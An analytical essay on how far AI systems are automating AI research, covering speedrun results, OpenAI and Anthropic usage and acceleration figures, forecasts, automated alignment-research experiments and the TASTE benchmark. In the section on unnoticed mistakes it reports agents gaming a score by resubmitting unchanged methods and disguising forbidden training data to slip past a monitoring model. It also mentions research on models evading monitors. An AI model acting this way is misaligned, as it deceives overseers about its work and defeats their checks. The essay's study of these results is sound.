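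Secrecy is harder to rule out, because a company that finds a cheaper way to train its models has good reason to keep it private. Anthropic calls such methods "compute multipliers", and in a passage that Willison quoted in November it described them as an advantage that rivals would find hard to copy. Companies do publish some results. Google announced that AlphaEvolve had found a way to cut Gemini's training time by 1%, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to make its models generate text over 15% more efficiently. Sol launched and monitored the training of a speculator, a small model that drafts text for a larger one to check. The Gemini improvement is about the size of a typical AI record on nanoGPT, and OpenAI's is much larger than any of those records. Anthropic, however, still described Claude finding compute multipliers "entirely by itself" as something that would happen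 in the future.

Anthropic has also restricted what outsiders can do with its models. According to METR, the company's report on Fable 5 describes measures that make the model less effective at work on frontier language models, such as building systems for training across many machines. At first, users weren't told when these measures were active. The restrictions may have held back some research, but they can't explain much of the speedrun result, since Fable 5 beat every other model Prime Intellect tested.

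METR suspects that unreported AI use may explain some of the progress from late 2025. It is also unclear how far the models' training data included the answers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said whether it trains on the speedrun, and METR found signs that agents starting from a much older record had been trained on later solutions. Both problems affect the history of records more than the controlled tests. METR and Prime Intellect measured what agents could do from a known starting point, and neither secrecy nor uncredited AI use can explain the 1.5% or the failure of every new idea in May. The tests can't show how a laboratory's best unreleased model would do, and they took place before OpenAI's largest mathematical results.

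Developers may soon train models directly for this kind of work. In a July talk, *the era of (auto) research*, Bakouch (2026) proposes using the speedrun as a training environment and rewarding any model that beats the last record. Models would then learn AI research by the method that worked for proofs, but checking a record would take much more compute than checking a proof. If trainers ran each attempt only once, they would often reward luck, and the model might get better at producing many slightly different versions of the same code.

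## OpenAI's automated research intern: what the work is made of

OpenAI's researchers give their agents a much wider range of work than the speedrun, which is one narrow problem with a score. On 6 September 2026, the same day as "An Alien Mind", OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of this work and announced that it had met its goal, set the previous autumn, of having an "automated research intern" by September.

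OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that handles clearly specified research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person several days. The intern doesn't have to choose the tasks. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

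### Three agent workdays for every human one

By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents a day at the prices customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. In total, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June.

Use has kept growing. In a November update, OpenAI put the October median at $2,400 a day and the average running time at 5.7 workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. The median rose fourfold in about two months, which fits the trend Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

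The 3.1 figure measures how long agents run, not how much they produce, so it doesn't support Kahn's reading that agents produce more than three days of research output for every day people work. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless idea adds a full workday to the total, and four agents attempting the same repair for that long add four. The spending figures also count wasted and duplicated work.

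OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these numbers. Each researcher who runs experiments now runs more of them than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI also has much more computing power to run them on. It also counts people who build infrastructure or manage projects as researchers.

The November update also included a survey of 101 people. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. This is better evidence of the agents' value than running time is, although the trade was hypothetical.

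### What the agents do

OpenAI sorted the tokens the agents produced into the six phases of AI research. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, that category had grown, as had technical help and the monitoring of training runs. High-level planning still made up a minimal share.

Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers could get technical help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions so it could work on other improvements. Researchers also post less in one of the main channels for asking other teams for support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they now ask those questions instead.

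Counting tokens makes planning look smaller than it is. A decision to drop a project can take one sentence, while the project's code takes thousands of lines. Even if agents made half of OpenAI's decisions, planning would be a small share of their tokens. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists, found that those exploring new directions often asked AI to propose what to investigate.

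OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities is better evidence that people do most of the planning. In interviews for the November update, researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. One researcher had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than the agents.

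### How often a person has to step in

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. In the six months before the September account, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The November update gives the share of tasks that agents completed with no intervention:

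| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Suppose a task takes a researcher six hours, and briefing an agent and checking its work takes one hour. If the researcher has to redo every failure from scratch, delegating the task takes an average of 1 + 0.87 × 6 = 6.2 hours at March's success rate, which is slower than not delegating, and 4.9 hours at October's. The real savings are probably larger, because a failed attempt may still be useful and the researcher can do something else while the agent works.

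Some of the improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, since The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks changed. In September, OpenAI also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. It is usually clear within hours whether an agent has fixed a crashed job, but it may take months to learn whether an idea was worth testing. The success rates therefore lean towards work with a checkable result, where training on verifiable rewards should help most.

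The rates also vary widely by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. An agent that completes about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone would presumably do worse on tasks that take several days. OpenAI's claim to have an intern therefore depends heavily on the words "under human direction".

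### Where a theorem prover would fit

None of the six phases consists of proving theorems. Researchers use mathematics all the time, but mostly for short calculations, such as deriving a loss or analysing an experiment.

Take the reinforcement learning that OpenAI uses to train its reasoning models. The model gives answer x with probability p(x) and receives a reward r(x). To raise the average reward, Σ p(x)r(x), researchers need its gradient, but they can't add up every answer the model might give. Since ∇p = p∇log p, they can rewrite the gradient as

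∇ Σ p(x)r(x) = Σ p(x) · r(x)∇log p(x)

The right side is an average over the model's own answers, so a sample of answers is enough to estimate it. Errors usually come after this derivation, when someone turns it into code. Suppose wrong answers get a negative reward and the code divides each answer's term by its length. A long wrong answer then gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one, so the model may learn to write longer answers when it is wrong. Verifying the formula in Lean would not rule out this bug unless someone also proved that the code follows the formula.

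Analysing an experiment can be just as short and just as easy to get wrong. Suppose an old model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly and a new one answers 530 of the same questions correctly. If the new model corrected 60 of the old one's mistakes and made 30 new ones, only those 90 questions affect the difference. The standard error of the difference is then √90, or about 9.5 questions, and the gain of 30 is more than three times as large. This analysis requires no new theorem, but a researcher who overlooks that the questions were the same and treats the scores as independent will get a standard error of about 22 and conclude that the gain could easily be luck.

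A model with a lot of mathematical training is probably good at both calculations, so some skill may well transfer. But both calculations are far easier than an Olympiad problem, and OpenAI hasn't published a measurement of how much that training helps its agents.

Formal proof might be more useful for inference and serving code, where the agents do worst. Some of this code has an exact specification. For example, a faster matrix multiplication program should give the same answer as the slow one, apart from rounding, and a proof could guarantee that it does. But ordinary tests already catch many such errors, and agents may be failing for other reasons, such as writing code that is correct but too slow.

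### What instant theory would be worth

Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much a perfect theorem prover could speed up AI research. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. If theory takes up 10% of AI research and AI makes it instant, the overall speed-up is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If coding, debugging and monitoring take up 60% and AI makes them ten times faster, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.17. These shares are illustrative, and theory's real share is probably below 10%.

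A theorem prover becomes more valuable as other work is automated. Once AI has sped up the engineering, work that used to take 100 hours takes 46, and 10 of those hours are theory. Making theory instant then cuts the total to 36 hours, so research goes 28% faster, compared with 11% without the engineering speedup. Automating any other task that agents can't yet do well, including choosing what to work on, also becomes more valuable.

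The formula also counts only time saved on work that people were already doing. μP mainly saved computing power, because developers no longer needed hundreds of expensive runs to tune a large model. A calculation based on researchers' hours leaves out that saving.

### Is computing power the real limit?

Suppose a company can spare 1,000 GPUs for experiments, and testing an idea takes 100 of them for a day. The company can test ten ideas a day, whether they come from 20 people or 2,000 agents. Once all the GPUs are in use, writing code faster only adds to the experiments waiting to run.

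An episode in August suggests that OpenAI has such a queue. The company restricted work on Astra after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the number of GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but the allocation to other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run, although those may have been less valuable than the ones they replaced.

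Those who expect faster progress reply that better researchers get more out of the same chips. If bugs ruin 30 of every 100 runs and agents catch all of those bugs beforehand, the company gets 43% more useful results without buying more GPUs. Agents can also make the computing more efficient, as AlphaEvolve did for Gemini. Theory has its best chance to contribute here too, because if chips are scarce, a theorem that makes experiments unnecessary helps more than an agent that sets them up faster.

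Forecasters disagree about how much faster a lab's staff would have to work to double its overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling its own progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed from its model Claude Mythos. If that gain was fourfold, staff would have to work about 40 times faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that about five times faster would be enough, and gives a figure of about eight times from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

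Setting the speed-up in Amdahl's law to 2 gives p = 0.5/(1 − 1/s), which shows what share of research each estimate treats as limited by people:

| Estimate | How much faster people must work to double progress | Implied share limited by people | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40× | 51% | 2.05× |
| AI Futures Project | 8× | 57% | 2.33× |
| Redwood Research | 5× | 63% | 2.67× |

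The estimates of how much faster people must work differ eightfold, but the implied shares are close. The last column shouldn't be taken literally, because the formula assumes that people working faster doesn't reduce the time spent waiting for chips, which is what the two sides disagree about.

### Anthropic's figures

The best evidence on this dispute comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks before publishing *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They used the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration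 to AI. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

If this is right, limited computing power has not yet stopped AI from speeding up AI research, and Anthropic's earlier estimate looks too pessimistic, since its staff are very unlikely to be working 40 times faster. But a benchmark index isn't the same as overall progress, and much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

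Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the analysis of bottlenecks was also redacted. Anthropic had also been more cautious in public than in private. In August it said that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

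In September, Anthropic published a disclosure closer to OpenAI's, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, where leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while people supervise. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents. One copy of Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and another rated how automated it was. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

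Claude's ratings of its own contribution need independent checking. Even if the 26% figure is right, it is too small to account for a doubling of speed by itself. If that work took no time, the overall speed-up would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35. To double the overall pace, the other 74% would also have to go about one and a half times as fast, which seems possible given how much of it Claude collaborates on.

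Google DeepMind doesn't seem to have published comparable figures. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away".

### Jack Clark's forecast

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Clark's *Automating AI Research* defines this as having an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor. He expected a demonstration on a smaller model within a year or two.

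The argument rests mainly on engineering. In Clark's view, the field mostly advances when people take a system that works, make it bigger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. Radical ideas such as the transformer are rare, so AI could automate much of this work without having any. Clark supports this with a series of tests:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-Bench) | about 2%, late 2023 | 93.9%, Claude Mythos Preview |
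| Reproducing published research (CORE-Bench) | 21.5%, September 2024 | 95.5%, December 2025 |
| Machine learning contests (MLE-Bench) | 16.9%, October 2024 | 64.4%, February 2026 |
| Speeding up the training of a small model | 2.9×, May 2025 | 52×, April 2026 |

Anthropic expects a person to need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up on the last of these tests. The 52-fold gain was measured from much less optimized code than the 1.5% gain that METR's agents achieved on the nanoGPT speedrun, where the code had already been through 78 records. Frontier training code is probably closer to the speedrun code in how optimized it is, so the 52-fold gain is weak evidence of how much faster a company could train its next model.

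Mathematics has a small part in Clark's case. Two of the seven benchmarks in PostTrainBench, a test of how well agents can train small models, are mathematical. Models trained by the best agents scored 25% to 28% on the test, compared with 51% for models trained by people. When Clark asks whether AI can be creative, the main example is a Gemini model that attempted about 700 Erdős problems and produced 13 solutions, only one of which the mathematicians involved considered interesting. Clark thought this might be an early sign of the intuition that research needs, but that mathematics and computer science might equally be unusually suited to AI.

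AI's mathematical results have become far more impressive since then, with the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs. These proofs leave little doubt that AI can have original ideas in mathematics, but they don't settle whether mathematics is a special case. The pretraining insights that OpenAI's researchers credit to Codex are more relevant to that question, because they concern AI research itself. But without details of what Codex contributed, it is hard to tell how original those insights were.

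Other forecasts have moved earlier. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. Almost any curve fitted to a share that rose from under 1% to 26% in six months will reach 100% soon. But the remaining tasks will increasingly be the ones that agents find hardest, and a curve fitted to the easier tasks can't show how long the harder ones will take. Cautious forecasts have also been unreliable recently. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz also cites, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

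## Automated alignment researchers and the TASTE test: research without a proof checker

High-level planning makes up very little of the work that OpenAI's agents do, but this could be because people prefer to do the planning themselves. Two studies from August 2026, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, tested models more directly on AI safety research, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. In one, agents tried to correct bad behaviour in small models and saw how well each attempt scored on benchmarks. In the other, models chose between research proposals that nobody had carried out.

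### Ten failures and a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten alignment failures to work on, one at a time. An alignment failure is when a model behaves differently from how people intend. The ten included sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), deception, and claims that a source doesn't support. The models with these failures were small, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

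For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more, the "automated alignment researchers", then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results, trained the small model for about half an hour on one GPU, and sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read each other's results and build on each other's code. The rules barred them from using test data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model, and a monitoring model read the code of every method to enforce this.

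Each failure had three to five public benchmarks. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (new result − old result) / (1 − old result)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 50% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 33% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't succeed by neglecting one benchmark. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, although slight damage could go undetected.

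The agents improved the score on all ten failures. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark kept secret from the agents, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Tests with Petri, a tool that puts a model through adversarial conversations, showed improvements on almost every failure. The agents seem to have needed several benchmarks, because those that worked on only one found nothing that generalised.

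Anthropic's earlier experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, followed a similar pattern. Nine agents spent 800 hours and about $18,000 on a training problem measured by a single score, and closed 97% of the gap to a model trained on correct labels.

### What it means to beat 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. People proposed ideas for seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both raised the score and passed the check for damage.

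The people had no chance to test and revise their ideas, though, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Suppose only 2% of an agent's ideas are better than the best human one. The chance that at least one of 150 is better is

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

The agents could therefore win almost every time even though their ideas were usually worse. Chen and colleagues see this as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct comparison. The model cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

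They also started 30 runs from a person's idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The scores were similar. But both groups read the same published research, and the first group could abandon its starting idea, so the comparison doesn't show that human ideas are useless. The agents relied heavily on that research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on non-sycophantic answers it had written itself, an approach that builds on a published one. When a judging model accepted only novel methods, benchmark scores held up, but the results on Petri were much better for one failure and worse for another.

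So this experiment required very little research taste. The people had to decide which idea was worth submitting, but the agents could try any idea that seemed plausible and use the score to choose among them.

A trial on a much stronger model was more realistic. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a model slightly more capable than itself. The trained model scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Sonnet was optimising for that audit, which covered only the ten failures, so the two versions could differ a lot in other ways.

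### Judging proposals that nobody has tried

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judgement when there is no score to guide it. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for safety research, modelled on projects that full-time researchers had pitched to fellows at Anthropic. One proposal was to study whether a model working inside a monitoring system picks up clues, such as delays, that would help it evade the monitor. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

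Even experienced researchers disagreed a lot about which of two proposals was better:

| Preferences included | Agreement with other researchers |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Only those held with strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| The final 92 pairs | 77% |

Guessing would give 50%, so discussion helped only when the researcher was also confident. The final test uses pairs that a confident researcher scored at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimated how well people would do on it using scores from researchers who hadn't discussed those proposals with the first researcher. This gave 77%, which they think is slightly too low. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

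Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, choosing the experts' favourite 60% of the time. The worst scored about 41%. Baig and colleagues partly blame the order in which proposals were shown, since reversing two proposals changed some models' estimates by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to.

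That second mistake may explain much of Fable 5's result. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, or about 51 right. Its overall score of 60% is about 55 right, so it got only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, where guessing would have got nine on average. Developers could close a good part of the gap with people by correcting this mistake, even if the model became no better at judging which research matters.

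### How much 92 pairs can show

If a model guesses on every pair, the standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 0.052

or about five percentage points. A 95% confidence interval therefore extends about ten points either side, and Fable 5's runs from 50% to 70%. Choosing the best of many models makes its score less impressive still. If all 19 had guessed independently, the best of them would have scored about 60% on average.

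A better sign of real ability is that Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason. It improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. But the uncertainty is larger than the formula gives, because the 92 pairs come from 50 proposals and some appear in ten pairs. If the pairs contain as much information as 50 independent ones, the standard error is seven points.

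The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and people is probably real. The estimate for people has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the gap has a standard error of roughly seven points, if we ignore the overlap between pairs. The gap is about two and a half times its standard error. The ranking of the models below Fable 5 means very little.

Even the lowest score, about 41%, doesn't show that a model was worse than guessing, because bad luck is an unlikely explanation only for scores below about 40%.

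### Research with a score and research without one

Claude Opus 4.8 ran the agents that beat 28 researchers' ideas, but its score on TASTE was within the range expected from guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol, which settled eight open mathematical problems in the simple Lean loop h1, also scored near chance. Sol's result is evidence against the idea that skill at proofs transfers strongly to research taste.

The evidence would be stronger if someone had carried out the proposals. TASTE measures agreement with experts, who had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or about six minutes each, before discussing them. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that this wasn't enough "to give a considered opinion". Chen and colleagues found that many ideas that experienced researchers thought worth submitting failed, so a model that disagrees with the experts may sometimes be right.

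Models may do better at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) measures this kind of taste in AI systems against that of human experts. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) cite analyses of "experimental research taste" which found that AI has overtaken human experts at directing its own research, and that its ability has doubled about every three months since the end of 2025. TASTE alone is therefore not enough to conclude that AI has no research taste. Models may be good at predicting which experiment will raise a score but bad at judging which project deserves four months of work.

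That difference matters because of cost. Testing 150 of the agents' methods takes about 75 GPU-hours. The projects that inspired the TASTE proposals were meant to last four months, with up to $15,000 a month for computing. Running 50 projects of that size would cost up to $3 million in computing alone and take months, so trial and error on that scale is too expensive and slow to replace judgement.

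Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They point out that most tests of progress towards recursive self-improvement use verifiable tasks. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote.

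That result is evidence of a gap, but showing that the gap is growing takes more than one measurement. TASTE provides weak evidence that it is growing, because models released between October 2025 and August 2026 mostly stayed near chance on it while their scores on other tests rose quickly. The analyses of experimental taste that Hall and Myers cite are evidence against this. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly as models improve, which should help to show whether the gap is growing.

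Other recent tests also found weaknesses in open-ended work, but in different parts of it. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the work of human research communities in four areas of computer science. The models were fairly good at finding the directions people were working on, but much worse at turning them into concrete approaches. Experts rated the ideas that no human paper shared as the weakest, so the models probably hadn't spotted opportunities people had missed. Hall and Myers found nearly the opposite in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. The difference may be that political economy has more standard designs to choose from, while in computer science the approach is often the new idea.

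Open-ended work outside research is also difficult for AI models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI's Kelly Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### When nobody notices the mistake

A score also makes an agent's work easier to trust. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In some of the others, the agent disguised forbidden training data to get it past the monitor. None of the 39 were among the methods the researchers reported, but the researchers had a fixed set of rules and tests to check against.

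Much alignment research has no such tests. For example, researchers may want to know whether a safety technique will keep working on models more capable than any that exist. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that automated research on such questions could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be wrongly confident that a new model was safe. This could happen even if the agents were trying to help.

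In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) proposes delegating "number-go-up tasks", whose results anyone can measure, even to AI systems that people don't fully trust. Researchers would then have more time to decide which numbers are worth raising. This division of labour seems sensible for now, but it relies on people for research taste, which an automated AI researcher would need to have itself.

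### Could a year-long proof teach taste?

Jakub Pachocki replies that a year-long mathematics problem also requires judgement, starting with what to do on the first day. In the interview published by The Transcript Desk, he says that being able to evaluate partial progress is central to making models work for long periods. If a model learned to do this from long proofs, it might also learn to tell which research projects are making progress.

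Developers could plausibly train mathematical taste by having a model continue a half-finished proof 100 times and counting how many continuations end in a proof that Lean accepts. If 30 succeed from one starting point and only five from another, the first is more promising. A model that learned to predict these counts in advance would have acquired a kind of mathematical taste, without anyone having to define it.

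Mathematics also gives faster feedback than most long research. AI can now solve in days some problems that people had failed to solve for decades, but in AI research, even an agent that thinks a thousand times faster than a person has to wait for a training run to finish. Daniel Paleka, in *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, argues that nobody really knows how to train taste, because evidence about which ideas are good is sparse and comes long after the idea. Long proofs would at least provide that evidence sooner.

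This would still take a lot of compute. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem produced about 130 billion tokens, so continuing an attempt of that size 100 times could take trillions. Developers would have to rely mostly on shorter problems, where the first decision matters less because there is time to try something else.

More seriously, proofs don't contain much of what a research judge needs to know. Baig and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most often (23% of cases) because they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Only experience with trained models can correct such expectations. In another 21% of cases, the experts weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. Long proofs might teach a model to estimate the chance of success, but proving a given theorem doesn't require judging whether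 it is worth proving.

Pachocki expects models to learn what good partial work looks like from ordinary text as well as from mathematics. Chen and colleagues suggest a more direct route, training models to predict whether an experiment will work before anyone runs it. Their own 1,601 attempts would provide examples, and at half an hour each they took only about 800 GPU-hours. If this training works, developers may not need year-long proofs to teach taste, although predictions learned from half-hour experiments may not hold for projects that last months.

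The TASTE results don't refute Pachocki. GPT-5.6 Sol may never have trained on problems of this length, and most of the results OpenAI released in October took far less work than a year-long project. A fair test would train one copy of a model on long proofs and another copy on short ones, with equal computing power, because the claim is about the length of the problems and not about mathematics in general. Both copies would then predict which of two machine learning projects will succeed, and researchers would carry out the projects to check the predictions.

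Such a test would need many more pairs than TASTE has. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% at the usual 5% threshold, each copy would have to judge about

2.8² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384

independent pairs, or somewhat fewer if both judged the same ones. With 92 pairs, only a difference of about 20 points would be reliably visible.

A clear advantage for the copy trained on long proofs would support Pachocki, especially if the advantage grew with the length of the proofs. If that copy became better at spotting promising proofs but no better at spotting promising experiments, it would have learned taste in mathematics but not the taste that AI research needs. OpenAI could run an easier first check on the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted for the October release. If a model can't predict which of those problems its successor will solve, it probably hasn't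 learned taste even in mathematics.
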